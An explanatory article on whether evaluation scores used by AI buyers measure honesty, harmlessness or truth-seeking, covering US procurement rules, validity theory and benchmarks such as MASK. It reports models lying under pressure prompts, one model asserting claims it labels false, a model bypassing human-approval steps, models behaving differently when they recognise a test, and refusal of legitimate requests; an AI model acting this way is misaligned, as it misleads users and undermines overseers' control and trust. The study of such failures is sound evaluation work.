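# Construct validity when buyers accept or reject AI systems on evaluation scores

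## How buyers use evaluation scores and what makes a score valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the attribute the test is named for. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly to check the score. Buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same difficulty. They usually want to know whether a system is honest or harmless, but they accept or reject it partly on benchmark scores, which record its performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and partly on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke forbidden behaviour.

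When a US federal agency buys a large language model (a program that produces text after training on vast amounts of it), a presidential order requires the model to be "truth-seeking". No available instrument measures truth-seeking directly. The agency gets a model card, in which the developer summarises how it trained the model, which risks it found and how the model scored on benchmarks. Suppose the card shows 91% on a set of factual questions and 84% on what its makers call an honesty test. A contracting officer has to decide whether these scores are a reason to sign the contract.

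### What US agencies must ask for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means, roughly, answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty when reliable information is lacking. Ideological neutrality means giving answers that do not favor a dogma. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies spend and manage. He issued the procurement rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies what to request from sellers and what to write into contracts. The rules cover any language model an agency procures, whatever the use. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages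 agencies to follow the rules there as far as practicable.

At a minimum, an agency must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for end users; and a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles. Vought notes that cards often include benchmark scores, along with summaries of training and risks, but he does not require them, so an agency could meet the minimum with a card that contains no scores.

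Some agencies will decide that they need more, for instance because the public will use the model. Vought lists evaluation results that they can request, including benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy on ambiguous versus straightforward questions, in several languages if the use requires it. They can also ask for the vendor's bias tests and the method behind them, such as paired prompts on political topics. Other possible requests cover red-teaming for biased output, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user message), and filters or extra training added by a reseller. Vought doesn't ask for the method behind the honesty scores, and he names neither a benchmark for honesty nor a passing score.

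Vought wants agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. A poor score alone is not enough for termination, but both sides of such a dispute would use the scores as evidence. An agency that lists scores among its evaluation factors may also use them to choose between offers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies to comply. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

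Agencies often buy through resellers, or from integrators who build the model into a larger product. Vought concedes that how much such a seller can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The score on the card is for the developer's model under the developer's test conditions, but the agency's staff will use the deployed system, which consists of the model together with its prompts, tools, filters, users and setting.

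The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of May 8 to its contracting officers, shows how one agency applies these rules. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, but for now excludes the contracts under which outside firms manage and operate the department's own sites. Before a solicitation goes out, the office that wants the system must complete an impact assessment and classify the system as low, moderate or high impact. The solicitation should then state the intended use and its boundaries and set "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds". The department gives no figures, so each buying team has to set its own. The system must pass validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before it is used, and monitoring continues afterwards.

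The department also attached a contract clause that requires the contractor to re-verify compliance every year, or on another schedule the government sets. The contractor must also keep documentation of its bias tests, its tests with ambiguous and straightforward prompts, and benchmarks for accuracy and reliability in domains relevant to the government's use. If the department finds a material failure, it can send a written notice and set a period for correction. After that, it may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or end the contract. The clause is much more specific than M-26-04, and its wording about relevant domains comes close to a validity requirement. But the contractor runs most of the tests, and although it also warrants "evaluation on appropriate benchmarks", the letter does not specify what makes a benchmark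 appropriate.

Other federal buyers have applied the rules differently. John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, sent acquisition leaders a set of templates on October 20, 2026, with solicitation language listing the documents vendors must submit. He called compliance mandatory but let components fit the language to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the government buys from, has largely dropped the language of principles. Its clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This is a promise about the contractor's work on the model, not about the model's traits. The contractor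 must also report within seven days any material change that makes outputs markedly less truthful.

GSA also kept a power that matters more for testing than any of this wording, which is that the government may run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools wherever language-model functions are a material feature and government data goes in or comes out, and formal rulemaking is still to follow. An agency that runs its own assessment no longer depends on the seller's card, but it needs a test of truthfulness that it can defend.

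### Whether agencies can test what they buy

For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies and reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four of them, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble working out how to test AI before and after making an award. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, said that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex.

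At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team behind a decision-support system struggled to write evaluation factors for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical experts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, then found that the contract's terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after award. Officials on Maven, a military image-analysis programme, said they could not hold vendors to their deliverables because the programme had started without well-defined requirements. They are now adding performance metrics before they award follow-on contracts. GSA runs performance tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

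GAO also pointed to OMB's advice, in an earlier memorandum on AI purchasing from April 2025, that agencies should test a system before award, using data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles as closely as possible the data the system will process in use. This advice is sound and anticipates much of what validity theorists would say, but it is difficult to carry out. GAO's findings show that agencies were short of people who could say what a test result means when the new rules arrived. They do not show how those rules are working, because agencies awarded the sampled contracts between September 2018 and February 2025, before M-26-04 existed, and several were for software that is not a language model. The sample also does not support generalisation to the whole government.

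The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places the duty to evaluate mainly on providers. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance, and declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing. The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A buyer should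 therefore check which date applies to the system on offer. The Act has no rule on how to show that a metric measures what its name suggests. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer, because its signatories undertake to run evaluations that have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Outside audits may soon give buyers another kind of evidence. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board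 committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duty, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it a formal version of industry self-regulation. Deadlines were set only in December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that they have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the audits assess controls, a buyer could learn from a clean one that a developer's monitoring works as intended, but not whether an honesty score measures honesty.

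### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the easiest thing to check about the 84% on the imaginary model card. It is the consistency of scores when a test is repeated on another day, with another grader, or with other questions of the same kind. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so answers vary from run to run, and any benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If the honesty test has 200 questions, the standard error from that sampling alone is the square root of 0.84 × 0.16 / 200, or about 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is then roughly 79% to 89%, so a rival that scored 81% may be just as good.

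Validity concerns what a score means. A construct is an attribute, such as honesty, that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Buyers who use such words about an AI system generally mean a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands safely on the shelf, and a model may likewise have a tendency to invent a source when it cannot find one, even if nobody has yet made a request that would reveal it. Buyers care about behavior under conditions that have not yet arisen, which they have to infer from behavior under the test's conditions.

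A score can be highly reliable and have little to do with the construct. A little algebra from classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test error, shows how. Write the score X of each model as the sum of a part that comes from the construct, a part that comes from some other stable feature of the model, and random error:

X = C + I + E

If the three parts are uncorrelated across models, their variances add up to the variance of the score. Reliability is the share of that variance that repeats, (Var C + Var I) / Var X. The share that reflects the construct is only Var C / Var X. Suppose the variances of C, I and E among the models on the market are 20, 70 and 10. The reliability is then 0.90, which most testers would call excellent, but honesty accounts for only a fifth of the variance, and the score's correlation with honesty is √0.2, or about 0.45. A second laboratory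 that repeated the test would get almost the same ranking of models, but that ranking would mostly reflect something other than honesty. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help, because it shrinks E and leaves I unchanged.

The I in this sum is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in score that come from something other than the construct. General capability is a likely source, because a more capable model will answer more factual questions correctly, whatever its tendency to admit ignorance. Answer format is another, since some models do better than others on multiple-choice questions.

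Construct under-representation is the opposite fault, in which the test leaves out part of what the construct covers. For example, an honesty test made up of single factual questions doesn't check whether the model will agree with a falsehood when a user presses it, or whether it will hide its own mistakes. If the buyer's definition of honesty includes these behaviours, the score covers only part of it. Reliability statistics will not reveal the gap, because they are calculated from scores that contain no data on the missing behaviours. Someone has to compare the questions with the definition to find it.

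Reliability still matters because it limits how valid a score can be. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate with honesty at 0.71 at most. A buyer who finds that a score varies widely from run to run need not go on to check its validity.

### Four accounts of validity

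Before the 1950s, testers mostly validated a test against a criterion. A selection test for pilots was considered valid if it predicted who would pass flight training. Attributes such as anxiety have no agreed criterion, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this gap in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things one can observe. Testers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether the scores match them. The evidence can come from differences between groups, correlations with other tests, correlations among the test's items, changes in scores over time, or studies of how people arrive at their answers.

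For a truth-seeking score, the network might include the predictions that models with higher scores fabricate fewer citations, that their scores fall if someone trains them to flatter users, and that the scores do not depend much on the length of the answers. If one of these predictions fails, Cronbach and Meehl saw three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the network is wrong, or the study was a bad test of the prediction. This is realistic, but it is also the weakest part of their account, because a seller with a vague enough theory can always blame the study. Cronbach and Meehl knew this and insisted that the steps from construct to observation be explicit and public. They would want a buyer to refuse to accept the word "honesty" until the seller has written down what honesty in that sense predicts and what would count against it.

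By the 1980s textbooks listed several validities side by side, and a test publisher could choose whichever one its product satisfied. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, argued against this in his chapter *Validity* (1989). He treated validity as a single judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a score, with the old validities as kinds of evidence for that judgment. He identified two general threats to validity, construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance. Under his view, the buyer of a language model would check whether the questions cover the trait, whether the model reaches its answers in the way the testers assume (rather than, say, by recalling the benchmark from its training data), whether results hold for other questions and settings, and how the scores relate to other measures.

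Messick also counted the consequences of testing as part of validity, which remains contentious. James Popham, an educational measurement specialist, replied in 1997 that consequences deserve attention but that including them in validity confuses a question of accuracy with a question of policy. Messick's position was narrower than his critics sometimes suggested. He held that bad consequences count against validity only when they trace back to a fault in the test. Suppose agencies reward models that acknowledge uncertainty, and developers respond with models that hedge every answer. If the benchmark credits any hedge, warranted or not, the excessive hedging reveals construct-irrelevant variance and counts against the score's validity. If the benchmark credits only warranted hedges and agencies simply dislike the result, their objection is to the policy of rewarding such models and doesn't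 bear on validity.

Messick's list is so long that a tester may never finish working through it. Michael Kane gave validation a place to start and stop. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the fullest statement of an approach he had developed since the early 1990s, Kane asks whoever proposes to use a score to write out the whole chain of inferences and assumptions from the test performance to the decision, which he calls the interpretation/use argument. The validity argument is then an evaluation of whether the chain is coherent and its assumptions plausible, with most attention given to the doubtful ones. Kane treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not of the test itself. For example, the claim that a model gave acceptable answers to 84% of these 200 questions needs very little support, but much more is needed to claim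 that it will be truthful when it summarises incident reports for an agency's security staff. The same score may therefore be valid for the first claim and not for the second.

Kane requires an interpretation strong enough to support the way the score is used, because people who write their own argument can make it easy to satisfy. A vendor may claim only that its score reflects performance on the benchmark, defend that claim easily, and leave the buyer to assume the rest. If the agency's decision depends on how the system behaves in its own offices, even a well-supported claim about the benchmark is an incomplete argument. Kane would want the agency to state in writing what it will do with the score, then provide evidence where the reasoning is weakest.

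Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought that these accounts of validity had drifted away from what most people mean by the word. *The Concept of Validity* (2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Under this definition, correlation is not enough to make a test valid. Taller people tend to be heavier, but a bathroom scale does not measure height, because weight moves the needle. A network of theory is not enough either, since it can be elaborate and false.

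Borsboom and his co-authors wanted instead an account of how the attribute produces the response. They pointed to the balance-scale task, in which a child sees weights at various distances along a beam and predicts which side will go down. A child who considers only the weights will fail exactly those items in which distance decides the outcome. The child's stage of development determines which rule the child uses, and the rule determines the pattern of errors, so the test measures that stage. Few psychological tests have such an account, and honesty benchmarks generally do not. To satisfy this definition, a seller would have to say what in the model makes it more or less truthful and how changing that would alter the answers. It would help to train copies of a model that differ only in the tendency at issue, then check whether the score changes with that tendency and stays the same when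 something else changes.

### What Kane and Borsboom disagree about

Kane treats validity as a judgement about a use of scores, which comes in degrees and can change when the use changes. Borsboom and his co-authors treat it as a fact about a test and an attribute, true or false whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it. They do not deny that usefulness, fairness and consequences matter, but they hold that these are different questions, and that putting them all under "validity" makes it hard to ask the simple question of whether the test measures the attribute.

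Kane and Borsboom would disagree about two cases that a buyer could easily meet. In one, an honesty score predicts very well which deployed systems will fabricate citations, but only because more capable models both score higher and fabricate less. Kane could accept using the score to screen out fabricators, given good evidence for the prediction. Borsboom would say that the buyer has a useful predictor but no measurement of honesty. In the other case, the score reflects a real tendency in the bare model, but the integrator's filters and instructions determine nearly everything that users see. The test meets Borsboom's definition of validity, but Kane would find it nearly useless for this purchase.

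The attribute also may not exist in the form the word suggests. A model might be honest about geography and evasive about its own errors, with no common cause inside the model for both behaviors. It would then have no single level of honesty, and Borsboom's first condition would fail. Kane's approach would still work, because the buyer could drop the general claim and argue for a narrower one for each kind of task.

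A contracting officer will find Kane's approach easier to apply, because the officer has a specific use in mind and no theory of what truth-seeking would be inside a neural network. But Borsboom's causal question still matters. Under M-26-04 the trait itself is a contract matter, so an agency that moves to terminate may have to argue that a model is not truthful, and a score that only predicts something convenient will not support that argument. The causal question also matters because developers replace models every few months. If the score and the good behaviour went together in last year's systems only because both followed from general capability, a developer can break the connection without noticing. A buyer has better grounds to expect the connection to last if the same thing raises the score and produces the behaviour.

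### From answers to a decision

The contracting officer with the model card can follow Kane's advice and write out the chain of inferences, which has four steps from the model's answers to the decision to sign the contract.

| Inference | What the buyer has to believe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to score | The grading was correct, and other questions of the same kind would give much the same result | Errors in the answer key, a careless automatic grader, too few questions |
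| From score to disposition | Models score differently because they differ in truthfulness | Construct-irrelevant variance, construct under-representation, training on the test |
| From disposition to behaviour of the deployed system | The tendency persists with the agency's prompts, tools, filters and users | New instructions, longer conversations, a model that acts differently when it recognises a test |
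| From behaviour to decision | The expected behaviour is good enough for this use, and better than the alternatives | An arbitrary pass mark, or no thought for what each kind of mistake costs |

A strong inference does not make up for a weak one. If the officer gives each of the four inferences an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. These figures are only illustrative, and real inferences are rarely independent. If developers have trained on a benchmark, for example, that will probably weaken several inferences at once. Still, even when each inference looks fairly safe, the conclusion can be more likely than not to lack support.

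The rules on buying AI cover these inferences unevenly. The minimum disclosures under M-26-04 may let the officer begin to check the step from answers to score, provided the card gives the number of questions and the grading method. The enhanced disclosures help a little with the step to the deployed system, because the agency learns which filters and instructions a reseller has added. The Energy Department's validation testing before deployment addresses that step more directly. Its accuracy thresholds apply to the step from behaviour to decision, although each team has to justify its own numbers. The rules offer almost no help with the step from score to disposition. An agency can request an honesty score, but no provision requires the seller to show that the score measures honesty.

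A buyer can sometimes skip that step. An agency can test the complete product on its own tasks, with data the vendor has never seen, count the false statements, and predict future behaviour from the results without relying on the concept of honesty. OMB's advice of April 2025 amounts to this. This shorter argument is often the best one available, but it holds only to the extent that future tasks resemble those tested. An agency that wants to know how the model will behave in a situation it did not think to test is again asking about a disposition, and needs the longer argument.

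## Defining the trait the score is supposed to show

Anyone who infers a disposition from a score has to define that disposition first. Without a definition, nobody can say which questions the test should contain or which influences on the score are irrelevant. It also helps to write the definition down before looking at any results, because "honest" is a loose word and a seller can usually find some measure of it on which its product does well.

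Such measures can diverge widely, as they did for Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, contains at least three results that could count as evidence about honesty. The model falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier Claude models did. But it was more likely than recent models to comply when a system prompt asked it to assert something it had elsewhere identified as false. On factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, it declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. These results disagree because the tests measured different traits. Differences between laboratories cannot explain the disagreement, since Anthropic ran all three tests on the same model.

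### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and candour

Suppose an agency employee asks an assistant when a regulation took effect and whether it has checked the date against the official register. The answer is accurate if the date is right. It is honest if the date matches what the assistant believes, so an assistant that sincerely gives the wrong date is honest but inaccurate. The assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Candour about its own actions is a further trait, which here means truthfully telling the employee whether it checked the register.

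Accuracy, calibration, candour and honesty each require different evidence. A tester needs an answer key to measure accuracy. Measuring calibration also requires the system's stated confidence on many questions, because a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated. Measuring candour requires a log of what the system did. Honesty is the hardest to measure because the tester must find out what the model believes, which an answer key does not show.

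Developers have often treated accuracy as if it were honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 model card in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models give accurate and factual information. A model can raise its honesty score on such a test simply by knowing more.

### How the MASK benchmark detects a lie

Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built MASK to separate lies from mistakes. They define lying as saying something that differs from what one believes, intending the listener to accept it as true. To avoid the dispute over whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, they count as a belief any answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another.

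Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition whose truth the testers know, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The tester first sends a "pressure prompt", a human-written scenario that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. The tester then removes the pressure and asks about the proposition directly, three times. If the three answers agree, the tester counts the model as having a belief. For yes-or-no propositions, the answers to two related questions must also fit. In one group of examples, the system prompt supplies the facts, so the tester skips this check for a belief.

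A second language model reads the replies and extracts the position each one takes on the proposition. A program then records a lie if the model's statement (S) differs from its belief (B), and an honest answer if they match. Evasive replies, and examples on which the model has no stable belief, go into a third category. Comparing B with the truth gives a separate measure of accuracy. Comparing only S with the truth would not distinguish lies from mistakes.

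The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time, so about one verdict in seven is open to question. After removing the pressure, they also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether its previous reply had been a lie. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

The 2025 study's main finding was that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used for training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The second correlation needs careful interpretation because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasion and missing beliefs also raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, so its score was 73.4%. No model in the study was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of that score came from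 replies that were neither honest nor lies.

This scoring rule also works against larger models, which hold stable beliefs more often and so have more opportunities to lie. If a small model holds a stable belief on 50% of examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies in half of those cases, they score 75% and 55% despite being equally prone to lying. In a comment on *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers' post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed counting only honest answers and lies. The researchers replied that the scores in an appendix exclude examples without a belief but still include evasions.

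Later results also look different. The LessWrong post *smarter models lie less* compared MASK scores with three capability benchmarks, using 24 to 28 models for each. The correlations were all positive: 0.52 with a set of abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), 0.47 with the mixed benchmark LiveBench, and 0.15 with the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. The post covered different models from the 2025 paper and used benchmark performance rather than training compute, so both findings can be right. But a buyer should not assume that a more capable model is less honest.

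The best models now score far higher than those of early 2025. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, uses 500 examples that developers have not seen, and its top score is 96.28%. The top score in the September 2025 version, Scale AI's *MASK*, was 96.13%. The November 2024 release of GPT-4o scores about 60% in both. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of results across models. If that holds for the top model, subtracting those results from its score means it plainly told the truth in only 61% to 71% of examples.

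Progress has also been uneven. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK. Mythos 5.1 has since scored below every other Claude model released after Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to prompts that steer the model into writing, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 labels the claim false, then complies on the grounds that the request is "low-harm".

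It is debatable whether this is dishonesty. Ren and colleagues' definition requires an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the scenarios and don't check for it in each reply. An agency that writes its own system prompts will never ask the model to lie about the moon landing, so it may not mind a model that would, but an agency that lets outside contractors configure the model has more reason to care. MASK also excludes lies of omission, so a model that summarises an audit and leaves out the damaging half would pass. The benchmark supports only the narrow claim that a model rarely contradicts its own stable beliefs when someone pushes it to, and a buyer would do better to record that claim than to call the model "honest".

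### Three traits called harmlessness

"Harmless" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, or that it avoids causing harm nobody asked for. The second meaning matters most when the model can change files or send messages. Buyers usually also want the model to answer innocent questions that merely sound dangerous, as a poison-control office would need. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests but would answer none of these innocent questions.

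Anthropic tests these separately. It sent Mythos 5.1 single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without a system prompt, and judged 94.67% of the responses harmless, the lowest figure of the five Claude versions compared. The model refused 0% of innocent requests in the same areas, the best result. On unrequested harm, it was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that require human approval, but explored the limits of its permissions somewhat less. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed the opposite pattern on requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

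Even the first trait depends on what counts as harm. Much of Mythos 5.1's shortfall came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the request but then give related practical details. In one case it refused to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders marked many such answers as failures, though a health department that runs a needle exchange might consider them successes.

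### Rival definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality

The two traits that M-26-04 makes conditions of purchase are just as open to interpretation. Truth-seeking, for example, includes both answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty, and one product can be better than another at the first but worse at the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 58 |
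| Wrong answers | 25 | 7 |
| Declined to answer | 5 | 35 |
| Correct minus wrong | 45 | 51 |
| Wrong answers as a share of those attempted | 26% | 11% |

Model A is more truth-seeking if the term means giving the truth as often as possible, but Model B is if it means avoiding falsehood. A general rule would subtract a penalty w for each wrong answer, so that A scores 70 − 25w and B scores 58 − 7w. B then scores higher whenever w is above two thirds. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark behind Anthropic's factual results, sets w at 1. That is a reasonable judgment about how much errors matter, but an agency whose staff verify every answer might prefer a lower penalty than one that publishes the answers directly.

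Neutrality is even harder to define. Suppose an official asks three products to argue for and then against a new tariff. One declines both requests, another writes two equally persuasive essays, and a third summarises the economic evidence each time, whichever side it favours. If neutrality means treating both sides alike, the first two are equally neutral. If evasion counts as a fault, the first product is less neutral than the second. Anthropic, for instance, measures refusals and excessive hedging on political topics in its audits. If neutrality means following the evidence, the third product is the most neutral, yet a test that compares paired essays would probably score it as biased. The order's phrase about not favouring a dogma doesn't settle which definition applies. The agency has to choose one, and a seller can reasonably ask to see it in the solicitation.

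### Proxies for safety

Designers of safety benchmarks often leave such choices unstated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and found that only 79 explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The paper calls the usual result a "proxy-of-a-proxy". A designer starts with an abstract idea such as safety, picks prompts to represent it, and then reduces the replies to a number such as a refusal rate. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve people's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the two are related, yet readers may take such a score as a measure of harm in the world.

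The review shows which parts of a trait benchmarks often leave out. In 143 benchmarks, or 68%, the test consists of isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply, although people often reach a harmful result over a long conversation. About 81% cover only risks that researchers already knew about, and 79% rely mainly on a pass rate, which gives a rude remark the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard these counts as indications of trends. A single-turn test may still be the right one for a buyer who has defined the trait as refusing a plain request for a dangerous recipe.

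To make refusal rates reflect actual harm more closely, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using request frequencies from a large collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual prompts, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual prompts. After weighting by request frequency, the gap is much wider, with about one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its formula and inputs give this one.) The method assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark, and it does not account for how serious each failure is.

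In another demonstration, the researchers tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. The share of inadequate responses was 12.5% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and 9.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They then estimated the total burden of potential harm from the number of teenagers using each company's product and the severity of the failures. Claude's burden was the smallest, while GPT's was about 14 times as large and Gemini's seven times. The estimates are rough, but Gemini ranks ahead of Claude on the first measure and behind it on the second because the two measures define safety differently. A school choosing one chatbot for its pupils should look at the rate per response, whereas a regulator concerned with the whole country has reason to look at the total.

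### Asking the model about itself

Psychologists often measure traits with questionnaires, and this would be an easy way to measure them in AI systems too, if the answers predicted behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, examined when they do. They gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five inventory asks about broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other kind, based on the psychological theory of planned behaviour, asks about attitudes and intentions in one task, such as how carefully the model means to turn over cards in a gambling game. They then had each model perform the tasks, and calculated how closely its answers tracked its behaviour under different settings and prompt wordings.

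When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour fairly well. The average correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.22 for risk-taking. The correlation for the Big Five never exceeded 0.07 on these tasks. In separate conversations, which are closer to a buyer's situation, the correlation for honesty was still 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell to −0.07. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but their sycophantic behaviour changed, apparently because the questionnaire influenced it only when both were in the same conversation. In a fourth task, on stereotyped associations, the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall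 when the conversations were separate.

The result for honesty is encouraging, but "honesty" here means something close to calibration, because the task concerned how well models state and revise their confidence. The correlations also describe changes within one model, so they don't show that a model that calls itself more honest than a competitor is in fact more honest. Ren and colleagues have some evidence on comparisons between models. They inferred from models' stated preferences how much each valued honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, over dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Valuing honesty more was moderately correlated with lying less on MASK. A model's description of itself gives a contracting officer at most a reason to test a particular behaviour.

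### Whether the trait belongs to the model or the system

So far the traits have been traits of a model, but an agency's staff will use a system that someone has built around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the difficulty as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the deployed system's behaviour, and M is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. S is the scaffolding, which includes prompts, memory, document search, interface and tools. C is the context, meaning the users, the subject matter and the human oversight. Someone who knows only M cannot work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

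In their example, two clinical systems have identical weights. The first passes each question to the model and returns its reply. The second requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers, while the second asks for the missing details before answering. A benchmark that tests the model alone must give both systems the same score.

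Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which system prompt had been used, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on traits such as helping the user verify the answer. One of the prompts asked for this help. On requests that left out important details, that prompt raised Claude's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, averaging 1.25, compared with 0.50 under the prompt that asked for verification help.

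Each of these averages comes from 12 transcripts, and the researchers varied the model and the system prompt but not the users or the oversight. Claude's perfect score partly shows that it follows instructions, since the prompt asked for what the raters were looking for. The contrast between the models is more informative, because an integrator who used Claude's results to predict the prompt's effect on GPT-4o would have been quite wrong.

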